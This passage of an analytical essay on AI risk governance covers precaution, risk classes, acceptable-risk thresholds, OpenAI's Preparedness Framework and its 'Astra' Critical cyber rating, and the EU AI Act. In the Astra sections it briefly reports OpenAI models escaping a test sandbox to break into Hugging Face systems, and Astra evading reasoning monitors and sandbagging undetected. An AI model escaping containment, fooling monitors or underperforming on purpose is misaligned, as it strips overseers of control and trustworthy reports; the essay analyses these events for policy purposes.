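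Finally, they want thresholds for action that don't require complete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards as soon as interim red-teaming results show a dangerous capability. Their main argument is that when harm spreads rapidly, the damage from delay multiplies, while the losses from acting early often only add up.

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $2 million a month and would completely prevent a possible harm that starts at $1 million a month and doubles every month. Over six months, the safeguard costs $12 million, while the harm, if it is real, totals $63 million. Acting immediately is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is more than about 19%. Over ten months, the harm would total $1,023 million, and a chance of about 2% would be enough. If the harm stayed at $1 million a month, the safeguard would cost more than it saved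 even if the danger were real.

The answer depends almost entirely on the doubling, which can't continue forever. Kolt and colleagues therefore advise regulators to consider how closely an AI system is connected to other systems and whether feedback could make the harm grow. They leave setting thresholds to future work.

### How much precaution?

The main objection to precaution is that it gives up the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that precaution can be justified on ordinary cost-benefit grounds when harm multiplies. This argument works only if the lost benefits don't multiply as well. If a hacking model would help security teams repair flaws, and each repair would make later attacks harder, then the benefits lost by holding the model back would also multiply.

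Some of the disagreement arises because people use "precaution" for two different policies. Kolt and colleagues describe a precautionary principle that often requires people to prove an activity safe before they begin. A developer could hardly do this for a general-purpose model, because its uses are so open-ended. IRGC's version is milder and aims mainly to keep important decisions reversible and help society cope with surprises. In its work on synthetic biology, the design of biological systems not found in nature, IRGC argued that regulators must not simply restrict every development that involves uncertainty.

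*Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* adds that potential victims and beneficiaries should help scientists and officials decide how cautious to be. They would discuss how large a safety margin the potential victims want and how much the beneficiaries will pay for it. This is a sensible reply to the objection that precaution ignores benefits, but it leaves open what to do if the two groups can't agree.

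The milder version's small, reversible steps help only when harm appears quickly. A six-month trial might reveal that criminals are misusing a hacking model, but it could easily miss an effect of companion chatbots that appears only when teenage users reach their twenties and try to form relationships.

### Mixed risks and disputed labels

All three AI cases involve more than one kind of difficulty. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* acknowledges that most risks combine such difficulties. It suggests that nuclear energy is high in complexity and ambiguity but relatively low in uncertainty, and that information technology in smart cities is high in all three. Klinke and Renn's 2012 article offers a decision tree for working through such cases.

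The rule that high ambiguity always calls for public deliberation is harder to apply to AI, because somebody disputes almost every prominent AI risk. Following the rule strictly could require a citizens' panel for most of them. It seems better to classify the separate questions within each risk. In the bank example, experts can study the model's errors, and a wider group can discuss what counts as fair.

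People will also disagree about how to label a risk. A company may prefer "complex", because the scheme then relies mainly on experts, while its opponents may prefer "uncertain", because that supports precaution. According to the chapter, discussion among experts may reveal more uncertainty and ambiguity than the first assessors noticed, especially if social scientists take part. That helps only if the company doesn't choose all the experts.

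The classes aren't fully separate either, since uncertainty can result from unresolved complexity. *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks* (Aven and Renn, 2020), co-written by one of the scheme's main developers, re-examined how to interpret the four classes and suggested a modified system.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects more broadly to fixed risk categories because companies adapt to them. A company might split up a product, rename it or pass the risk on to its customers, so that harm moves elsewhere while compliance appears to improve. For instance, the maker of a companion chatbot could relabel it as a homework helper, or teenagers could move to a less careful service. Paz presents no data on how often this happens. Paz proposes mapping the people and organisations involved, simulating how they would respond to a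 rule, and revising the rule as they adapt. This wouldn't end disputes about classification, because someone would still have to decide what to include in the map, but it would make regulators consider how companies will react to a label before applying it.

IRGC notes that the character of a risk can change over time, which is another reason to treat any label as provisional. When people can't agree on a label, they can compare the consequences of choosing the wrong one. A chatbot developer may lose a few months if it holds a public debate about a problem that turns out to be technical, but if it treats a real dispute as technical, it may lose the public's trust and have to start again. With a hacking tool that is already spreading, the delay could be the worse mistake.

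## Judging whether a risk is acceptable

However people classify a risk, they can't decide whether it is worth taking from the assessment alone. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000. Doctors might readily prescribe it for cancer but not for headaches. The assessed risk is the same in both cases, but the cancer patient has more to gain and fewer alternatives.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its size, the benefits that come with it, whether the people exposed receive those benefits or agreed to the exposure, whether the harm is reversible, and how much it would cost to reduce the risk further. Cost matters most for tolerable risks, which have to be reduced, and does not matter for intolerable ones.

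British safety regulators use a test for tolerable risks called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). An operator has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. Because the test is weighted towards safety, an operator would probably still have to adopt a measure that costs $6 million and prevents $5 million of harm.

### How nuclear regulators set limits

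Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. The agencies and outside auditors then inspect the companies repeatedly.

In the United States, the operator of a nuclear plant must show that the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core is below 10<sup>-4</sup> per reactor-year. At this limit, a country with 100 reactors could expect one damaged core per century. A separate limit of 10<sup>-6</sup> applies to large releases of radioactivity. A plant at both limits would have to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core accidents, so its operator can't rely only on making accidents rare.

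France uses a stricter limit for core damage. Britain relies less on numbers and more on keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Each operator submits a safety case, a document that lists the hazards and argues that reducing the risk further would cost too much for what it would achieve. The regulator then judges each plant individually. This approach can force improvements at a plant that already meets any reasonable numerical limit, but it leaves more to the regulator's discretion. The American limit is easier for outsiders to understand, but its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the calculation that the operator compares with it.

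Governments have often introduced such limits late. The US adopted safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Behrens and Özcan sensibly want AI regulators to act before a comparable disaster. But a nuclear limit depends on engineers being able to calculate how often a reactor will fail, and nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose model with similar confidence.

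### Applying a limit to an uncertain estimate

In the invented ransomware example, the model would add about $10 million a year in expected losses after safeguards, but the true figure could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million. Suppose a regulator has set a limit of $20 million a year. The central estimate is below the limit, but the upper end of the range is above it, so the regulator also needs a rule about uncertainty to decide whether the developer may release the model.

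The table compares three possible rules. For the second, suppose experts see a 25% chance of a $50 million loss, a 50% chance of a $10 million loss and a 25% chance of a $1 million loss. The last column shows how much of the added harm the safeguards would have to stop for the model to pass. In the example they stop 80%.

| Figure to compare with the limit | Loss per year | Result | Share of added harm that safeguards must stop |
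|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $10 million | Pass | 60% |
| Average, weighted by the experts' odds | $17.75 million | Pass | About 77% |
| Upper end of the range | $50 million | Fail | 92% |

The weighted average is a natural choice, but the model passes only narrowly by that measure. If the experts thought the chance of a $50 million loss was 30% instead of 25%, and the chance of a $1 million loss correspondingly lower, the average would be $20.2 million and the model would fail. Few experts could justify choosing 25% over 30% on a question like this.

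Using the central estimate is reasonable for small, reversible risks, where a regulator makes many similar decisions and the errors roughly cancel out. Using the upper end makes more sense when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who never agreed to it. Using the upper end also gives the developer a reason to pay for better evidence. In this example, the model is within the limit if it raises attackers' success rate by no more than two percentage points, so a study that ruled out a larger increase would turn a fail into a pass. Under the central rule, a developer that already passes has little to gain from such a study, which could raise the central estimate above the limit.

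A rule that uses the upper end could block almost any new model, because somebody can always imagine a worse case. A regulator could limit this by specifying how unlikely a case must be before assessors may ignore it, but setting that threshold would be another judgement about how much risk people should bear.

Someone must have the authority to choose the rule for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and should choose it before seeing the risk estimate. A developer that chooses afterwards can pick a rule that its model passes. If that choice turned out badly, the victims of an attack would bear the losses.

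A limit on one model's expected loss also leaves two gaps. Five developers could each release a model that adds $10 million in expected loss, and all would pass although together they add $50 million. And a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $200 billion attack has an expected loss of only $20 million a year, the same as frequent small attacks that add up to $20 million a year. A regulator that cares more about the huge attack would need a separate limit on its probability, as American nuclear regulators have for large releases of radioactive material.

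### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how much harm they expect from it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management. Unlike the general standards, the frameworks usefully specified which capabilities to test for and what should happen after a dangerous result. But they often left unclear why a company had chosen a threshold and how likely or severe the harm would be once a model crossed it.

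Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because a developer can test a model before release but can't observe the resulting harm until later. However, the danger a capability poses depends heavily on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how well potential victims defend themselves. In the ransomware example, a two-percentage-point rise in attackers' success rate is a meaningful threshold because it corresponds to a $20 million loss with the existing safeguards.

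OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ransomware losses of the size in the example would fall far below this threshold, though OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many lesser harms.

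Each area has two thresholds. A "High" model could significantly increase existing dangers, and before deploying it OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

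OpenAI can change all of this without the agreement of any outside body. An internal advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The same people decide whether to accept the residual risk of a release, again without needing outside agreement.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This is understandable for one company, because its safeguards prevent less harm once attackers can use another model. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would influence how much protection all the others provide.

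*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as sounding "extremely high". It also criticized OpenAI for leaving it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. That question became urgent when OpenAI had a model at the Critical level within seventeen months of publishing that version.

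### What the "Critical" rating triggered

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also started monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

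OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

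An earlier security incident also contributed to these delays. During security tests, other OpenAI models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI began the two-week pause after that incident, so it is hard to tell how much the rating alone would have slowed the company.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers was to have access for advanced cybersecurity work.

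The evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is fairly strong. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute said that this supported the rating, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

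Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold still requires judgement, because terms like "many" and "hardened" have no exact meaning. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that the model succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for an earlier model, but solved none in the most difficult category. Someone who reads "hardened" strictly could therefore doubt that the model had crossed the threshold, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

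It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt development. The 2025 framework described security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August, when Astra was already close to or over the Critical threshold. In late September, after the release, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

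OpenAI set the Critical threshold in advance, but it worked out what would be enough to get past it only when it had a model waiting. It could argue that it broadly kept its promise, because the controls it introduced in August were the missing Critical standard and it paused whatever did not meet them. But few people would trust a nuclear operator that wrote its own limit for core damage while applying for a licence, however careful its engineers were.

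### How much risk remained

The AISI result doesn't show whether Astra was safe enough to release, because the institute tested what the models could do without their cyber safeguards. The case for release depended on how well those safeguards worked, and most of the published evidence on this came from OpenAI.

When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but the share of harm prevented could be higher or lower than the refusal rate. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further protections, including systems that detect misuse and block accounts. A developer would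 therefore need to estimate the share of harm prevented separately before comparing it with any limit.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded during sabotage tasks, and it could underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined than its predecessor to break security rules, and Astra broke them less often in its tests. OpenAI did not say in either of its September announcements how large the remaining risk was, or how large a risk would lead it to withhold the model.

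The rating led to delays, expensive monitoring and restricted access, and OpenAI disclosed more about its reasoning than it needed to. However, readers could not tell whether the company had accepted the equivalent of $2 million or $2 billion a year in expected losses.

### Acceptable residual risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. Providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools, must reduce the risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". For harms such as discrimination, it would be hard to choose a number.

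One legal interpretation fills the gap with the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which the Act does not demand zero risk. A provider must address the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, apply state-of-the-art measures, and justify the remaining risk. It can stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the harm they prevent. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures, nobody should deploy the system.

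The hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 well-qualified applicants because of career gaps. Suppose the vendor could cut this to 40 by cheaply retraining the tool, and the employer could cut it to 10 by having recruiters read every application. It would be unreasonable to accept 100 wrongful rejections when cheap retraining would prevent 60 of them. Whether the employer may stop at 40 depends on the cost of the recruiters' time and the kind of harm that remains. If the 40 rejections amount to unlawful discrimination, the employer can't excuse them by pointing to the cost of avoiding them.

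This interpretation gives providers a workable question and requires them to explain their answer. But ALARP does not fit the text perfectly, because the Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. Read literally, it could require measures that a British nuclear inspector would consider disproportionate. The interpretation is also clearer about when a provider may stop reducing risk than about who should make the final decision about the remaining risk.

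Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU conflates the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. After reviewing research on trust and on AI in the public sector, they conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that the EU cannot count on this approach to produce public trust. They also warn that people's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is.

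Acceptable risk and trust do not always go together. A benefits office might use software whose error rate is within an agreed limit, yet routinely ignore people who report errors. The software's risk could be formally acceptable, but claimants would have good reason not to trust the office. Teenagers, on the other hand, may trust a companion chatbot because it is friendly, even if its risks are unacceptable.

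An official finding of acceptable risk means only that someone compared a risk with a standard and was satisfied. Risk limits may still be useful, and the Act's requirements may be strong enough. But before relying on such a finding, people might reasonably ask who set the standard, whether those at risk had any influence on it, and what happens if the finding is wrong.

### Should developers or public bodies set the limits?

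Developers know their models best and can act quickly. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities the day after reaching that conclusion, while a public agency that had to consult on a new rule could easily have needed months. Company thresholds also gave developers a basis for action when regulators had set no numerical limit for these dangers.

A developer earns money from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the harm. Even a developer that sincerely wants to be careful may therefore prefer the central estimate of a risk to the upper end of the range. Developers can also choose different limits, and the people exposed to their models have no say in those choices. A public limit would apply to every developer in a country, so a careful company would not lose business to a domestic competitor that accepts more risk, though it could still lose business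 to companies abroad.

Some developers want governments to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to "enact safety and security requirements" for developers and others. Companies have their own reasons for wanting particular rules, and large developers can often afford compliance more easily than small ones. Still, OpenAI's request makes it harder to argue that government requirements are inherently unworkable.

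Public bodies could also set bad limits, because they may lack technical staff, give in to political pressure, or copy a number from another industry without good reason. Access to models is a smaller obstacle than measuring their risk. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but no agency has reliable risk estimates to compare with a limit. A precise limit on a risk nobody can measure would mostly favor assessors who make optimistic estimates.

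A sensible division of responsibility would follow the nuclear model. A public body would decide how much expected loss and what chance of catastrophe people should have to bear, and how to treat uncertainty. Developers would propose the capability thresholds and safeguards that keep a model within those limits, and would have to show their reasoning. They could revise a threshold quickly when tests improved, but without raising the risk that other people bear.

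Until risk estimates are good enough to set a common limit, governments could require each developer to state, before it tests a model, its own limit and how it will handle uncertainty in the estimates. If one company accepted $20 million a year in expected losses to others and another accepted $2 billion, the public could at least see the difference and ask for an explanation.

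## Writing the judgement into law: risk-based regulation of AI

Once a government has decided how much risk people should have to bear, it must turn that decision into duties for particular organisations. For AI, the dominant way to do this is risk-based regulation, which *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) sums up as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules".

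Researchers who study regulators also use "risk-based regulation" in a slightly different sense. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, use it to mean at least that an agency directs its enforcement at the firms that most threaten its objectives. No agency can enforce every rule in every firm, so it sets priorities by risk. A food inspector might visit a sushi restaurant every few months and a shop selling tinned soup every few years, though the same hygiene law covers both.

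A country needs both kinds of risk-based regulation, because even if its legislature sorts AI systems carefully into risk classes, the agency still has to choose which of perhaps thousands of high-risk systems to inspect.

### A regulator's five tasks

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, reports two lists of five items from Black and Baldwin. One list covers the design of a risk-based system, in which the regulator decides what is at risk and how much risk it will tolerate, then assesses firms, ranks them and allocates its staff accordingly. Black and Baldwin call these steps "core elements", while Fry calls the items on both lists tasks.

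They reserve the word "tasks" for the work of putting regulation into practice:

1. detecting undesirable or non-compliant behaviour;
2. developing tools and strategies to respond to it;
3. enforcing them on the ground;
4. assessing whether they work;
5. modifying them if they don't.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) includes the same tasks and outlines how its approach could apply to British environmental and fisheries controls.

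Black and Baldwin separate the tasks because a risk score helps much more with some than with others. It can show which firm needs attention, but not how the regulator should respond. A well-meaning firm that doesn't understand the rules may need only advice, while a firm with the same score but worse intentions may need the threat of a fine.

Black and Baldwin's example of two imaginary companies shows that a risk score can also mislead a regulator about where to spend money. Millco poses 80 units of risk, and £5,000 of enforcement would cut this to 20. Scatterco poses 90 units, but it is badly organised and spread over many sites, so the same £5,000 would cut its risk only to 70. A regulator that always targets the highest score would choose Scatterco and achieve a third of the reduction. Always choosing the cheaper case would also be a mistake, because firms would then have a reason to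 make themselves hard to correct. Black and Baldwin therefore want regulators to record risk and ease of correction separately, so that the choice between them is visible.

The banking crisis of 2007–9 damaged the reputation of risk-based regulation in Britain, where many people thought it had failed to protect the public. One lesson Black and Baldwin draw is that financial regulators had to look beyond individual firms to risks across the whole system. AI regulators could make the same mistake by assessing a widely used hiring tool one employer at a time.

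### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the main application of risk-based regulation to AI. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This is narrower than IRGC's definition, which also covers uncertainty about the consequences. The Act has four risk tiers for AI systems and separate rules for general-purpose models. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

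| Category | Examples | Main rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; inferring emotions at work or school, with medical and safety exceptions | Ban | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Unacceptable risk, added in 2026 | Sexual deepfakes made without consent; child sexual abuse material | Ban, with conditions | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High risk because of the use | Hiring, education, credit scoring, border control | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
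| High risk as part of a regulated product | Safety components of medical devices or lifts | Largely the same | From 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark artificial content | Since 2 August 2026; some older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No specific duties for the system | – |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation; extra duties for models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

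The hiring tool and the bank's credit-scoring model both count as high-risk. A companion chatbot usually belongs in the limited-risk tier, so its provider mainly has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. That disclosure does little for a lonely 14-year-old who already knows it. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age and cause significant harm, but someone would have to show that a particular chatbot does this. The Act has no middle option for a product whose long-term effects are unknown.

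The newest ban, introduced by the 2026 amendments, is less absolute than its tier suggests. It treats sexual deepfakes made without consent as intolerable, but doesn't cover every image generator that could produce them. A provider that doesn't intend its system for this purpose breaks the ban only if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This seems a sensible way to write a ban for a technology with many uses, though courts and regulators will have to decide how good the safeguards must be.

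### The delay to the high-risk rules

As of December 2026, the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules were due to start.

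The reasons for the delay were mostly practical. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date could significantly raise the cost of compliance, which is plausible, since vendors had no finished standards to follow. But the delay also put companies that had prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that had waited.

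Systems already on the market get further relief. If a vendor sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline of December 2027, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline. How much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change, because AI products rarely stay the same for long.

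The Omnibus also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. They now only have to take measures that support it. Another change lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data would do and strict safeguards are in place. An employer could use such data to check whether its hiring tool rejects one ethnic group more often, but the provision doesn't require such checks.

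### Article 9 and the vendor's own judgement

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current text of the risk-management duty for high-risk systems. The provider, usually the developer, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then evaluate the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. After the system goes on sale, the provider must use the data it collects to look for further risks and repeat the process as needed.

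Providers must test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. But Article 9 gives no figures, so the vendor of a hiring tool could decide that wrongly rejecting a quarter of qualified applicants is good enough. A standards body or a regulator would have to show why that error rate is too high.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor of the hiring tool would have to deal with a bias against career gaps, since it can retrain the tool. The vendor has much less control over an employer that sets the cut-off too high, and almost none over the employer's competitors all using the same product. The Act gives employers some duties, but Article 9 makes nobody responsible for the combined effect on job seekers.

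The vendor will also check its own compliance. Among the high-risk uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. A provider can even decide that its system isn't high-risk, if the system poses no significant risk of harm. It must register the system and document its assessment, which authorities can ask to see. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so most tools that rank job applicants probably don't qualify for it.

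### General-purpose models and the code of practice

A general-purpose model has no single use that would put it in a tier, so the Act regulates the model itself. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The European Commission can add others based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

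Under Article 55, developers of these models have to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to explain how to do this in detail, which the Act does not. According to the law firm Arendt, the code appeared on 10 July 2025, and three weeks later the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed that it was adequate.

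The code's safety chapter deals with four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs it has to write a safety framework with criteria for when each risk is acceptable, and must not proceed with a model that fails them. It also has to send the framework, and a report on each model, to the Commission's AI Office.

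Developers therefore still propose their own limits, much as OpenAI did for Astra, but a public body, the AI Office, can now ask them to justify those limits. Whether this makes a difference depends on how strictly the Office examines their justifications. If it accepts whatever criteria a developer offers, the result will be much the same as self-regulation, though developers will have more to document.

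Signing is voluntary, and signatories don't get a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show the Commission that they meet the duties in another adequate way. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed.

### The Act measured against the five tasks

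The table compares the Act in December 2026 with Black and Baldwin's tasks. "Delegated" means the work falls mainly to companies or private bodies.

| Task | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting problems | Delegated, and not yet required: providers classify, test and monitor their own systems | Mostly delegated: developers notify the Commission and test their own models |
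| Developing tools | Delegated and late: private standards bodies write the technical standards | Done: the code of practice exists |
| Enforcing them | Missing until December 2027 | Done on paper: the Commission has had its powers since August 2026 |
| Assessing whether they work | Missing: no results yet and no agreed measure of success | Partly done: the Commission has to evaluate whether the code achieves its objectives |
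| Modifying them | Done: the 2026 amendments; the Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses | Done: the Commission can designate further models |

Black and Baldwin describe environmental regulators in England and Ireland that let firms carry out their own risk assessments. Such delegation becomes a problem when the agency has no independent way to notice a bad assessment. An agency that reads only a vendor's documents can check whether the vendor tested for bias, but it may not notice that the test data contained hardly anyone with a career gap.

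The assessment task is the weakest. To tell whether the rules for hiring tools reduce wrongful rejections, the EU would need to know how many qualified applicants such tools reject now. Because of the delay, researchers have a year to collect those figures. Without them, officials may measure success by the number of companies with complete documentation.

The EU has shown it can amend the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) appeared in November 2025, and its changes became law eight months later. But the main change responded to missing standards and the cost of compliance, not to evidence about how much harm high-risk systems cause. Without a way to assess results, regulators will mostly hear from the companies that bear the costs.

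### Is the Act really risk-based?

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act don't follow it. In Ebers's view, the Act doesn't weigh an AI system's benefits against its risks, relies too little on evidence, and mostly assigns systems to categories in advance instead of judging each case. Ebers argues that this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, supported the research, though Ebers describes the work as independent.

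Whether the complaint about benefits is valid depends on what the Act is for. Ebers uses legal scholar Cary Coglianese's list of four possible goals for risk regulation: eliminating all risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balancing risk reduction against cost. According to Ebers, the Act aims for a balance. A recital does call for proportionate rules, but Article 9's tests are acceptability and technical feasibility. The legislators seem to have mixed several goals, so they may have deliberately left out a full comparison of risks and benefits.

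Ebers is right that benefits matter in judging whether a risk is acceptable. But if the vendor of a hiring tool could offset the employer's savings against the applicants' losses, it could justify almost any rate of wrongful rejection. A test of benefits would therefore need to account for who receives them.

Ebers also considers the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with a risk-based approach, which should regulate applications and not technology. This objection is less convincing, because attackers can misuse a model with strong hacking skills in ways that no deployer chose, and often only the developer can reduce the risk in time. Ebers's principle is a stronger argument against the Act's use of training compute as a first test, because compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do or who will use it.

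Ebers thinks the EU can repair these problems without rewriting the Act. The Commission could use guidelines and delegated acts (detailed rules that the Act empowers it to adopt), and codes of practice and technical standards could bring the requirements closer to the actual risks. The EU has since taken some steps of this kind. For example, the Digital Omnibus clarifies that an AI component used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. But Ebers's plan relies heavily on standards and guidance, and the postponement happened because these were late. The plan would also give more power over values to the standards bodies that Amodio criticises.

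### What is lost when harms become risks

Calling something a risk suggests that somebody can estimate its probability, but for many AI systems nobody knows what the harms will be, let alone how likely they are. Fry argues that the Act's tiers imply such estimates, though the Act does not explain how anyone arrived at them. Like the Act's sociological critics, Fry sees the tiers as value judgements that only look technical.

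Experience with food safety supports part of this. Fry cites research by Borraz and colleagues, which found that France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK scored the risks of food businesses very differently under the same EU rules. If inspectors can't agree on a common method for restaurants, despite a long record of food poisoning cases, agreeing on one for AI will be harder still.

Fry also argues that the tiers overlook harms to marginalised groups. Speech recognition may work badly for people with certain accents, who then have to change how they talk to use it. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" may return mostly pictures of black women. Neither product would necessarily count as high-risk, and each incident may seem minor, but the same people may encounter such failures every day. Fry at one point places educational AI in the banned tier, although the Act treats it as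 high-risk. The argument doesn't depend on this error.

Fry is right that legislators should explain their categories, and the Act offers little explanation of why one use is high-risk and another isn't. Fry's point about unknown probabilities is less damaging, because a government must decide how to treat a new technology whether or not it calls the dangers risks. But it could be more open about which categories rest on evidence and which on caution or moral objections. Fry's own suggestions, more responsive regulation and the combined use of several kinds of regulatory tool, are fairly general.

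The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), asks what the law loses when it treats harms as risks. Risk regulation tends to focus on fixing a technology so that people can use it, and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all. Kaminski shares the worries about unmeasurable harms and hidden policy choices, and adds that risk regulation usually does nothing to compensate people already harmed.

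The strongest objection to the AI Act is that it doesn't compensate the people harmed. If a regulator found that the hiring tool had illegally discriminated against the 100 applicants it wrongly rejected, the regulator could fine the vendor and order changes, but the applicants would get none of the money. They can complain under the Act, but to get damages they would have to use other law, such as the rules against discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make some claims over AI easier to bring, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Lawsuits also produce information, because claimants look for evidence that a company would prefer not to find. A system based mainly on companies' own assessments produces less of that information.

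Kaminski's point about fixing technology applies less to the Act, because the Act bans some uses outright. For all other uses, though, the question is how to make the system acceptable. Article 9 offers little support to a town that doesn't want an algorithm, however accurate, to allocate school places.

### The case for sorting by risk

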